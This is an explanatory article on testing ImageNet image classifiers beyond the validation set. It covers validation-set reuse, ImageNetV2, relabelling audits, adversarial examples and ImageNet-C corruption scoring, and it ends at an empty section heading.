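# Testing ImageNet classifiers for robustness beyond the validation set

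## ImageNet, its validation set and the idea of a shifted test set

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "container ship". Since 2012 the leading classifiers have been neural networks with millions of numerical parameters. A training procedure adjusts these parameters until the network labels most of a large collection of example images correctly. ImageNet is the standard collection for training and comparing such networks, and researchers usually rank them by the share of 50,000 photographs outside the training data that they label correctly. This share is a poor guide to how well a network will label somewhat different kinds of pictures. Researchers have therefore built further test sets, some from newly collected photographs and others by adding noise, blur or a painted surface to the existing ones.

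### The dataset and the score

In August 2014 the full ImageNet held 14,197,122 labelled images in 21,841 categories, which follow WordNet, a database that arranges sets of synonyms in a hierarchy. The organisers of an annual competition that began in 2010 chose 1,000 of these categories. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how they built the competition data. The 2012 version, which researchers call ImageNet-1k or simply ImageNet, has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Each class has exactly 50 validation images and between 732 and 1,300 training images. No class contains another, but some are very similar, such as the 120 breeds of dog.

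To find candidate pictures, the team queried image search engines with each category's synonyms, in English and in translation. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then voted on whether each picture contained the object. The number of agreeing votes required varied by category, since people confirm a cat more easily than a Burmese cat. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test images by hand and found five wrong labels.

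A more common difficulty is that every image carries a single label, even if it shows several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program has no way to know which of the two the labeller had in mind. For this reason the competition scored entries by top-5 error: a program could return five labels and counted as correct if one of them matched. Most later work uses the stricter top-1 accuracy, which looks only at the class that the network ranks first:

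top-1 accuracy = (images whose top-ranked class equals the label) / (all images in the test set)

Validation accuracy is this quantity on the 50,000 validation images.

A difference between two accuracies can be given in percentage points or as a relative change, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019), a new training method called AdvProp raised one network's validation accuracy from 76.7% to 77.1% and another network's accuracy on a set of hard photographs from 6.7% to 7.1%. Both gains are 0.4 percentage points, but the relative gains are about 0.5% and 6%. Papers in the field often write points with a plain percent sign. Xie and colleagues, for instance, give a rise from 84.5% to 85.2% as 0.7%.

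### Four families of network

Much of the evidence on robustness concerns a handful of network designs, or architectures:

- AlexNet won the 2012 competition with a top-5 error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It is a convolutional network, meaning that it slides small filters across the image, and it has 60 million parameters.
- ResNet is a family of convolutional networks in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, which makes very deep networks trainable. The number in the name counts the layers, as in ResNet-50.
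- EfficientNet is a series of convolutional networks, from the small B0 to the large B7 and beyond, that scales up one basic design step by step.
- The vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and relates every patch to every other, where a convolutional network would slide filters.

Networks with the same architecture can have different validation accuracies if they are trained separately. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured 78.3% for a published ResNet-152, while Xie and colleagues obtained 79.0% with the same architecture and their own training run. Recht and colleagues measured 56.5% for AlexNet, so accuracy rose 28 points from AlexNet to an EfficientNet-B7 at 84.5%.

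### How the validation set became the test set

Researchers in machine learning usually set a network's parameters with training images, choose between versions of it with validation images, and get a final score from test images that nobody has used before. To preserve this separation, ImageNet's organisers have withheld the test labels for every year except 2010, whose labels they released afterwards. A team that wants a test score has to send its predictions to an evaluation server, which accepts at most two submissions a week.

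A case from 2015 shows why the limit exists. According to a notice from ImageNet (2015), a team at the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, including more than 40 submissions in five days. The organisers said the team's results were no longer comparable with anyone else's, because a team that can test many slightly different networks can pick the one that happens to score best and can also use the test images to guide its further research. They asked the team not to use the server or enter the competition for twelve months.

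Anyone could download the validation set's labels, so there was never a limit on how often researchers could test on it. Recht and colleagues observe that most publications report accuracy on this set, and they use "validation set" and "test set" interchangeably for ImageNet. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) still uses the validation images as its test set, because the real test labels are not public.

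Researchers therefore use the same 50,000 images both to choose a network and to report its accuracy. Training sets a network's parameters, but the researcher chooses the architecture, the size of each parameter update, the random crops and distortions applied to training images, and when to stop training. These choices, apart from the architecture, are usually called hyperparameters. A network is "tuned on the validation set" when the researcher trains several versions, scores each on that set, keeps the best and publishes its score. Although the network never trains on validation images, they influence which version the researcher keeps.

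With 50,000 images and a true accuracy near 77%, chance alone moves a measured score by about 0.2 points (one standard deviation). If a researcher trained twenty equally good versions of a network and their errors were independent, the best would score about a third of a point too high. Similar networks fail on many of the same images, so the real inflation from one such round is probably smaller. Still, many published improvements are only a few tenths of a point, and researchers have been selecting models on the same images for years. This can lead to adaptive overfitting, in which scores on the reused images rise faster than accuracy on new images of the same kind.

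*Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* follows a cleaner procedure. It holds out 50,000 training images for making choices and leaves the official validation images for the final score. This removes about 4% of the data available for training. The held-out images also differ in origin from the validation images. Recht and colleagues point out that ImageNet's training images come from several search engines, while its validation images come almost entirely from Flickr. The version of a model that does best on the held-out images may therefore not do best on the validation images.

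### Distribution shift

The difference in sources between training and validation images is a mild case of distribution shift. Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested on, while the class labels keep their meaning. Standard machine learning theory assumes that training and test images are random draws from the same source. Under that assumption, a model that scores well on the test set will also score well on future images from that source, up to sampling error. This no longer follows if the test images come from elsewhere. In practice, researchers overlook the small mismatch inside ImageNet and treat the validation set as the unshifted reference. They then measure accuracy on both this set and a test set with a deliberate shift.

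*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides shifted test sets by whether their images have been altered. A synthetic shift comes from modifying existing images by adding noise or blur, simulating fog or snow, compressing the file heavily, or repainting the picture in another style. A natural shift uses unmodified images collected in a different way.

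An experimenter can define a synthetic shift exactly, apply it to any image and compare the network's predictions before and after, so the alteration is the only possible cause of a change. Natural shifts are less precise, because nobody can write down exactly how one set of photographs differs from another in lighting, scene composition or the types of object shown, but they are closer to what a classifier encounters in use. Only an experiment can show whether a network that performs well on images with artificial fog also performs well on photographs from another source.

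Comparing a network's accuracy on any kind of shifted test set with its accuracy on the validation set is fair only if the labels are correct and the classes match. If labels are wrong, the network can lose points for correct answers. Taori and colleagues therefore chose natural test sets whose labels humans had thoroughly reviewed, reasoning that an ideal classifier should then show no substantial gap between the two scores. Several shifted sets cover only a few hundred ImageNet classes or fewer, so Taori and colleagues recompute the reference accuracy on the same classes before they compare.

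*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) instead groups the test sets by the ability they test. Its robustness group contains both artificially corrupted images and unaltered but difficult photographs. "Robust" in one paper can therefore cover two kinds of test image that another paper treats as fundamentally different.

### Adversarial examples

The most extreme synthetic shift is the adversarial example, an image changed by a small perturbation computed to make a particular network err. A photograph of a goldfinch 224 pixels wide and 224 high has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255 for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers in all. If each number can move up or down by at most 4, a value of 120 can end anywhere from 116 to 124. A person still sees the same goldfinch, but if the changes are chosen well, the network's top-ranked class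 changes.

The number 4 in this picture is the perturbation radius, usually written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed. For pixel-wise limits, researchers give it in steps of 1/255 of the full range, written as "ε = 4" or "4/255". Taori and colleagues also limit the overall length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared changes. A radius of that sort is not comparable with a pixel-wise one.

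Written out, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that makes the network's loss L (the number that training tries to reduce) as large as possible:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ whose entries lie between −ε and +ε

Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the network's parameters, which stay fixed during the attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the common method, starts by adding a little random noise to the image. It calculates for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, moves every value one small step in that direction, and cuts back any change that exceeds ε. Then it repeats the process. For ε = 4, Xie and colleagues took five steps of size 1. Recht and colleagues note that networks withstand random perturbations far better than these computed ones.

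PGD attacks one specific network, so an adversarial test is generated separately for each network. Gavrikov and Keuper see this as an advantage, because a model could in theory overfit a fixed set of test images but not an ideal test that keeps exposing new weaknesses.

Adversarial examples can also be used for training. Adversarial-only training replaces every image with an adversarial version, while AdvProp keeps the clean images and adds the adversarial ones. The radius then becomes another hyperparameter. Xie and colleagues trained each EfficientNet with AdvProp at radii from 1 to 4 and compared the best validation result with ordinary training on clean images (vanilla training). The small EfficientNet-B0 reached 77.3% with ordinary training, compared with 77.6% for AdvProp at radius 1 and 77.1% at radius 4, so whether AdvProp helps this network depends on a radius picked by validation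 accuracy. The large B7 reached at least 85.0% at every radius, against 84.5% with ordinary training, so AdvProp helped regardless of the radius chosen.

### Batch normalization

Most convolutional networks contain batch normalization layers, which respond directly to a change in the kind of image. Each filter in the network turns an image into a grid of numbers called a channel. During training, a batch normalization layer computes the mean and standard deviation of each channel over the current batch of images. It subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. At test time an image may arrive alone, so the layer uses averages of these statistics accumulated during training. In the EfficientNet training of Xie and colleagues, each new batch has a weight of one hundredth in the updated averages.

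The stored averages thus summarise the training images. If test images are noisier or paler, their channel values can have a different mean and variance, and the layer then rescales them by the wrong amounts. A similar problem can arise during training when clean and adversarial images pass through the same layer, because it normalises both with a single mean and variance. AdvProp addresses this with separate batch normalization, which keeps one set of statistics for each kind of image.

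### One network on three test sets

An ordinary ResNet-50 can score very differently on different test sets. Xie and colleagues report that it gets 76.7% of images right on the ImageNet validation set, but only 3.1% on ImageNet-A and 8.0% on Stylized-ImageNet. ImageNet-A contains unaltered but difficult photographs. In Stylized-ImageNet, an algorithm has replaced the textures of objects but kept their overall shapes.

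The first of these drops is partly a result of how ImageNet-A was built. The set contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, so a network of that type was bound to do badly, and it covers only 200 of the 1,000 classes. The second drop is harder to attribute to the choice of pictures, because Stylized-ImageNet consists of the validation images themselves in altered styles, with the same objects and labels, and the network still loses nearly 69 points. Some of that loss reflects the difficulty of the altered pictures, which Xie and colleagues consider much more challenging than the originals even for human observers.

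## What happened when the validation set was collected again

To find out whether repeated use of the validation set had inflated classifiers' scores, Recht and colleagues collected new images in the same way and tested existing classifiers on them. On the main version of the new test set, ImageNetV2, classifiers typically lost 11 to 14 percentage points of top-1 accuracy. Later work attributed most of that loss to how the new images were selected. Years of tuning on the original validation set account for a few points at most, and probably much less.

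### Repeating the collection

The team took candidate photographs from Flickr, the source of almost all the validation images. They chose pictures uploaded around the same time as those images, because objects such as mobile phones have changed in appearance. Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw grids of 48 pictures for one class, with a definition and a Wikipedia link, and selected those that contained the object. Each grid included at least six validation images, and at least ten workers judged it.

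An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it for its class. A low value suggests that the image is confusing or does not show the class. Because the grids included validation images, the team could also estimate selection frequencies for the original set, which averaged 0.71. They then drew three test sets from the same pool of candidates, each with 10,000 images, ten per class, and removed mislabelled images by hand.

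| Test set | Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same spread of selection frequencies as the validation images of that class | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Threshold0.7 | Any images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| TopImages | The ten images with the highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 |

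The often-cited accuracy drop of 11 to 14 points applies only to MatchedFrequency, the set most papers mean by "ImageNetV2". On TopImages, the same classifiers did slightly better than on the validation set. The 14-point difference between MatchedFrequency and TopImages is about as large as the gap between the weakest and strongest post-AlexNet convolutional networks in the experiment, even though all the images in both sets come from Flickr and passed the same manual check.

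### Overfitting or harder pictures

Recht and colleagues split the drop for any one model into three parts:

drop = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the part of the accuracy drop due to adaptive overfitting. The distribution gap is the part due to systematic differences between the new images and the old ones. Sampling error is the part due to chance, and with 10,000 images it is at most about one percentage point either way at 95% confidence, far too little to explain the drop.

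One model is not enough to separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, but the two explanations predict different patterns across many models. Later models have gone through more rounds of tuning on the same images. If tuning produced their high scores, they should lose the most accuracy on new images, and some should fall behind older models. If the new images are simply harder, all models should lose accuracy and their ranking should stay roughly the same.

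The team tested more than 60 classifiers, six of which appear below. PNASNet and NASNet came from automated search, VGG-19 is an older convolutional network, and Fisher vectors are a method that predates the success of neural networks on ImageNet.

| Model | Validation accuracy (%) | MatchedFrequency accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Rank, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1, 3 |
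| NASNet Large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4, 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21, 21 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43, 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64, 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 65, 65 |

The models' ranking barely changed. Among the neural networks, the better ones also lost slightly less accuracy, the opposite of what we would expect from overfitting. Across all the models, each extra point of validation accuracy came with about 1.1 extra points on the new images, and later work on robustness uses this relationship as its baseline. The team repeated the exercise on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images that takes little compute to experiment with and so has probably seen more tuning. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 3 to 15 points, and the best models again lost the least.

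Recht and colleagues point out a gap in this evidence. If tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, the models' order would also be preserved. Ruling that out would take a second sample from exactly the original source, such as images ImageNet's creators had set aside at the time, but the team knew of none.

### Noise in the workers' votes

MatchedFrequency was supposed to be as easy as the validation set, since the team had matched the two sets' selection frequencies. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching failed because ten votes give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would select an image.

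An invented example shows the effect. Suppose half of all people would select a weak image and 80% would select a good one. With ten voters, a weak image gets exactly eight votes about 4% of the time and a good image about 30% of the time. If 700 of 1,000 unfiltered Flickr candidates are weak, about 31 weak images and 91 good ones will get eight votes. About a quarter of the candidates with eight votes are therefore weak. Validation images have already passed one round of voting. If only 100 in 1,000 of them are weak, weak images make up fewer than 2% of those with eight votes. Replacing a validation image that got eight votes with a Flickr image that got eight votes therefore gives, on average, a harder picture.

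Engstrom and colleagues also worked this out in a simple mathematical model. If n people vote on each image, the new set is a blend of the intended distribution of selection frequencies and the unfiltered Flickr distribution:

new set = n/(n + c) × intended distribution + c/(n + c) × Flickr distribution

The constant c depends on the shape of the two distributions. In the illustration, c is 4, so ten voters leave 29% of the unwanted distribution in the set and forty voters leave 9%. More voters reduce the bias, but no finite number removes it.

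They then collected forty new votes per image. Validation images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and MatchedFrequency images 80.7%, whereas in the original votes MatchedFrequency had been two points ahead. Their workers were more reliable and selected more images overall, so only the gap between the two sets can be compared with the earlier votes. Reanalysing the original votes also supported the explanation, since matching with five votes per image instead of ten increased the average drop in accuracy from 12 to 14 points.

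They then reweighted the new images to match the selection frequencies of the validation set. Using the forty votes directly reduced the accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes are still noisy, so the same bias remains on a smaller scale. A standard statistical correction reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and an explicit model of the noise reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

The correction also weakens one piece of the evidence against overfitting. Engstrom and colleagues found that each additional point of validation accuracy corresponded to 1.13 ± 0.05 points on the new set before the correction and 1.01 ± 0.09 after it, so the claim that better models lost less no longer has clear support. The relationship is still linear with a slope near one, though, so better models remain better on new images.

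Nobody has worked out how much of the remaining 3.6 points comes from overfitting and how much from differences in the images. Some of the gap may be further bias, since the validation images satisfied both the original workers and the later ones, while the new images only had to satisfy the later ones. If the remaining differences make the new images harder, 3.6 points is roughly the most that years of tuning could have added to the average score.

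### Wrong and missing labels

ImageNetV2 copied the original labelling procedure, so it is poorly suited to finding faults in that procedure. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, kept the old images and collected new labels. The original workers had judged one proposed class at a time, so a feather boa could pass as a "quill" if nobody offered "feather boa" as an alternative. Some classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are also practically duplicates.

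Beyer and colleagues had six models propose candidate classes for each image. If all six agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it. For the other 24,889 images, five human raters judged each set of up to eight candidates. A statistical method then combined the answers, giving less weight to less reliable raters, and for animals it counted the original label as a sixth vote. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The remaining 3,163 images, about 6% of the validation set, received no label and were excluded. ReaL accuracy (for "reassessed labels") is the share of the 46,837 images on which the model's top-ranked class is one of the accepted labels.

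By this measure, the original ImageNet labels are only 90.0% correct, and two networks, NoisyStudent and BiT-L, scored slightly higher, at 90.6% and 90.5%. Progress also looked slower, since each extra point of validation accuracy corresponded to 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy in the weaker half of the models tested and only 0.51 in the stronger half.

One reason is that networks learn the biases of the labelling procedure. Pictures of desktop computers usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, and the single ImageNet label reflects which search term found the picture. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would agree with the "desktop computer" label in about 30% of cases, but NoisyStudent agreed in 71%. This kind of overfitting need not come from reusing the validation set, because networks can learn the same biases from the training images, which were labelled the same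 way. Those biases probably help on ImageNetV2 too, which would explain why the new images did not reveal them.

In a 2026 audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had seven trained annotators draw boxes around the prominent objects in every validation image. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including 3.8% of images that contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images show objects from more than one class. The annotators were not experts on animal species and could see model predictions as they worked, so their labels may also contain errors.

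The new labels change some rankings. Of the ten models tested, EfficientNetV2, which was trained on ImageNet's own labels, ranked third on the old labels with 87.1% but fifth on the new ones with 88.2%, behind two versions of SigLIP2, a model that learned from images paired with text. EVA-02, the best model on both sets of labels, gained only 0.05 points, while the general-purpose chat model GPT-5.4 gained 5.1. Small differences in validation accuracy between models trained in different ways can therefore reflect agreement with ImageNet's labeling mistakes.

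ImageNetV2 also contains wrong labels, despite the manual check. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of its 10,000 images are mislabelled, based on cases in which two very different models agreed with each other and contradicted the label. Wrong labels are more common in sets that researchers build by looking for images that models get wrong, because a wrong label also makes a model appear to fail. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% to 44% of the images in one such set, ImageNet-Hard, have a wrong label.

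### Why repeated testing does little harm

The rankings surprisingly survived, even though statistical theory allows for much larger errors. If researchers fixed a list of k models in advance and tested them on n images, the largest error in any measured accuracy would be on the order of √(log k / n). If they choose each new model based on earlier scores, a simple strategy can raise the error to the order of √(k/n). For 1,000 models and 50,000 images, ignoring constant factors, the error is about 1 percentage point with the fixed list and about 14 with the adaptive strategy.

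Real models do not come close to this worst case. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller et al., 2019) offers a reason, which is that models tend to get the same images right and wrong. When 66 ImageNet models were compared in pairs, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if they made mistakes independently. All 66 models were right on the same 28% of images and wrong on the same 5%.

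Repeated testing does less damage when models make similar mistakes, because a chance excess of easy images in the test set raises all their scores together. Testing another similar model therefore adds little chance of a lucky result. For a fixed list of models, the standard calculation guarantees with 95% confidence that about 257,000 can be tested on the validation set with every measured accuracy within one point of the true value. Taking the observed similarity into account multiplies that number by about four.

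Other mechanisms probably contribute. Researchers tend to build only on results that beat the previous best, which reveals less about the test images than using every score would. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) also cites work showing that a test with many classes is harder to exploit than one with few. The pattern also appears outside ImageNet. According to *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), an analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions found little evidence of severe overfitting.

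### What tuning does and does not explain

The evidence supports rankings better than absolute scores, a distinction that *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) also draws. A network with 80% validation accuracy is very likely better than one with 70%, on both new and old Flickr photographs. But the 80% score doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on other pictures, mainly because the validation images cover a narrow range, not because of memorisation. Changing the rule for choosing among correctly labelled Flickr photographs moved accuracy by 14 points, several times what tuning could plausibly explain.

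Borji (2023), in *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)*, describes ImageNet's test images as simple, clear close-ups. His own test set has 8,060 pictures, including drawings, generated images and deliberately odd examples. The best network he tested scored about 60% on it, compared with more than 80% on the validation set. Borji looked for unusual pictures, so 60% is not a typical score either, but the gap is far larger than any that remains in ImageNetV2. ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed from unusual angles, produces an even larger gap.

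Early stopping is a good test of this conclusion because it uses the validation set more directly than most tuning. The researcher measures validation accuracy after every pass through the training images, keeps the version of the model (the checkpoint) with the highest score and reports that score. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) note in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* that the official example code for the software library PyTorch does this.

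The inflation is probably small. Suppose two late checkpoints are equally good, and on 5% of the images one is right and the other wrong. The difference between their measured accuracies then has a standard deviation of √(0.05/50,000), or 0.1 points. Picking the best of several such checkpoints adds perhaps 0.1 or 0.2 points to the score, far too little to explain a drop of 11 points or even 3.6.

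Experiments on smaller datasets support the same conclusion. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on two image datasets and three text tasks, and compared choosing the best settings on a separate validation set with choosing them on the test set. On CIFAR-10, the two methods picked equally good models in 48% of runs, nearly always the same model. The average gain from choosing on the test set was about half the ordinary variation between runs, and the rankings of models hardly changed. The study did not include ImageNet, but luck should affect results less on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images than on the study's smaller test sets.

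Early stopping matters more when the difference between models is a few tenths of a point, like the 0.3 points that AdvProp added to EfficientNet-B0 at the best of four radii. If one method keeps its best checkpoint and the other reports its last, part of such a gain may come from the selection. ImageNetV2 is too small to check this, because the standard deviation of a score near 65% on its 10,000 images is about half a point. Choosing by validation accuracy also favours the checkpoint that does best on clear Flickr photographs, which may not be the one that does best on foggy, blurred or repainted pictures.

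## Corrupted images: how ImageNet-C is built and scored

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by distorting the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which already had labels. They applied 15 kinds of distortion, such as fog and blur, at five strengths each, and called them corruptions. ImageNet-C therefore contains 75 altered copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images.

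### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A lens out of focus, textured glass, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow, ice on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
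| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Poor lighting, local stretching, enlarged small images, lossy file formats |

A program generates each corruption, with some random variation where possible, so the fog differs from image to image. The corruption is often hard to notice at severity 1, but at severity 5 it can make the object difficult to recognise.

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how well a network handles distortions it was not trained on. Researchers should therefore not train networks on the 15 test corruptions, and should say so if they do. They may train on other distortions, including uniform noise and the usual cropping and mirroring. For tuning, ImageNet-C provides four "hold-out" corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation.

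ImageNet-C measures average rather than worst-case performance because its fog and noise are not designed to fool a particular network, as adversarial examples are.

### From 75 error rates to one score

A network tested on ImageNet-C gets 75 top-1 error rates, one for each corruption and severity. Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, averaged over the five severities, gets 92.3% of images wrong under impulse noise but 56.5% under brightness changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide each network's error by AlexNet's. For corruption c, with E(c, s) as the error at severity s, the corruption error (CE) is

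CE(c) = [E(c,1) + … + E(c,5)] for the network / [E(c,1) + … + E(c,5)] for AlexNet

The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 CEs, usually given as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Scores can exceed 100: SqueezeNet, a small network, scores 104.4.

A second score, relative mCE, looks only at the errors that the corruption adds. With E(clean) as the error on the unaltered validation images,

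relative CE(c) = [average E(c, s) − E(clean)] for the network / [average E(c, s) − E(clean)] for AlexNet

Relative mCE is also the average over the 15 corruptions. The example below compares AlexNet and ResNet-50 on two of them. ResNet-50's errors come from multiplying its published CEs by AlexNet's errors.

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error (%) | 43.5 | 23.9 |
| Error under Gaussian noise (%) | 88.6 | 70.9 |
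| Error under brightness changes (%) | 56.5 | 32.2 |

For Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's CE is 70.9 / 88.6, or 80%. The noise adds 47.0 points to ResNet-50's error and 45.1 to AlexNet's, so ResNet-50's relative CE is 104%. For brightness, its CE is 32.2 / 56.5, or 57%, and its relative CE is 8.3 / 13.0, or about 64% (62% in the published table, which uses unrounded errors). ResNet-50 therefore makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on noisy images, but its accuracy drops slightly more when noise is added.

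### When a lower mCE only reflects better clean accuracy

Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, compared with 100 for AlexNet. Its relative mCE is 105. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks and that most of the improvement in mCE came from higher overall accuracy.

A network can improve its mCE through lower clean error alone. If a network had ResNet-50's clean error and lost exactly as many points as AlexNet under every corruption, its error would be 19.6 points below AlexNet's on each one, and its mCE would be about 75. That is slightly better than the real ResNet-50's mCE, even though the network is no more resistant to corruption than AlexNet.

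Other networks did improve by more than their clean accuracy would suggest. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network whose layers pass their outputs to all later layers in a block, has a clean error of 25.6%, which is higher than ResNet-50's, but its mCE of 73.4 and relative mCE of 92.8 are both lower.

A network that guessed at random would score close to zero on relative mCE, the best possible result, because fog and noise would barely raise its error. Relative mCE is therefore useful only alongside the clean error.

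### Why mCE and average accuracy can disagree

Many papers report plain accuracy averaged over all corruptions and severities, which weights every corruption equally. mCE divides the error on each corruption by AlexNet's error on that corruption, so a point of accuracy gained on brightness counts 1.6 times as much as one gained on impulse noise.

A change that cuts a network's brightness error by 7 points lowers mCE by 0.83 points and raises average accuracy by 0.47. A change that cuts its impulse-noise error by 10 points lowers mCE by 0.72 and raises average accuracy by 0.67. The two metrics therefore rank these changes in opposite order. Published methods usually differ by several points, so the choice of metric rarely affects their ranking, but it can decide a close comparison.

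Papers that report "mCE" do not always divide by AlexNet's errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would do, and that a baseline with 100% error would turn mCE into the plain average error. In its tests on small images, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) divides by the errors of an ordinarily trained network of a different type. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) avoids the ambiguity by reporting both mCE and average error.

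### JPEG files, image size and missing corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also contains slight compression damage. Researchers can instead apply corruptions "in memory", running the corruption code and passing the result straight to the network. People can hardly see the difference, but Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found that it can change accuracy greatly. They trained an Inception v3, another convolutional network, on images with added Gaussian noise. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, it classified 57% of images correctly when the noise was applied in memory and 10% on the released files.

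| Accuracy (%) | In memory | Released JPEG files |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, ordinary training | 40.3 | 36.6 |
| Gaussian noise, trained with noise | 67.5 | 40.3 |
| Mildest fog, ordinary training | 67.3 | 61.3 |
| Mildest fog, trained with noise | 65.1 | 62.9 |

The Gaussian noise rows are averages over the five severities. Training with noise gained 27 points on images corrupted in memory but fewer than 4 on the compressed files, probably because compression alters the fine grain of the noise that the network had learned to ignore. On mild fog, training with noise hurt by 2 points in memory but helped by 1.6 on the files.

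Taori and colleagues therefore treat the in-memory and JPEG versions as separate test sets. AlexNet's published errors come from the JPEG files, so a researcher who tests a new network on corruptions generated in memory and divides by those errors will usually get an mCE that is too low.

The released images also have a fixed size of 224 by 224 pixels. Many newer networks take larger inputs, such as EfficientNet-B7, which normally uses images 600 pixels wide. These networks have to work on enlarged copies that lack the detail they get from ordinary validation images, so part of their drop in accuracy can come from the lower resolution rather than the corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich also provide a larger edition for Inception networks, but scores on it are not directly comparable with scores on the standard edition.

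Some papers change the list of corruptions. Gavrikov and Keuper report accuracy over 19 corruptions, the usual 15 plus the four hold-out ones. For AlexNet, this raises average accuracy from 21.1% to 21.9%, because the extra four are slightly easier. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests ways of editing a model's internal representation of an image, also uses all 19 but leaves out severity 5, because the object is often no longer visible at that level. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit for robustness research, keeps the original mCE and reports accuracy on its other test sets.

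Gavrikov and Keuper warn against copying scores from other papers into a comparison. They found that some authors had prepared their test images inconsistently, and note that even JPEG decoding software can affect accuracy. They ran all 48 of their networks on one system with identical image preparation.

### Training on images that resemble the test

The most common way to improve an ImageNet-C score is data augmentation, training on randomly altered copies of the training images. The rule against training on the test corruptions is harder to apply than it seems. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 with carefully tuned Gaussian and speckle noise and easily matched the best earlier result. Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions, and speckle noise is one of the hold-out corruptions.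 Three of the 15 CEs are for noise, so some of the gain comes from testing the network on the kind of noise it was trained on.

Removing the exact test corruptions from the training recipe does not solve the problem. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) trained networks on the small CIFAR-10 images with several augmentations, none of them blur, and tested them on motion blur. Geometric augmentations, which move or distort the image, helped a lot, while colour changes did not help at all. Training overlaid several altered copies of each image, and overlaid copies that are slightly shifted look much like a blurred image.

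To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used a network trained without the augmentations in question. They recorded how much a transformation t changes the output h of the network's last hidden layer, averaged over many images x:

f(t) = average over x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

Two transformations are similar if their f values are close. The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average f to the nearest f among 100,000 augmentations drawn at random from the method. The measure uses the nearest one because a network needs only a few relevant examples. Networks trained on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur had low error on impulse noise unless almost none of their training images contained it.

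They then trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic image operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, combinations closer to the corruption tended to give lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6. The correlation was weak for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression.

### Ten unfamiliar corruptions

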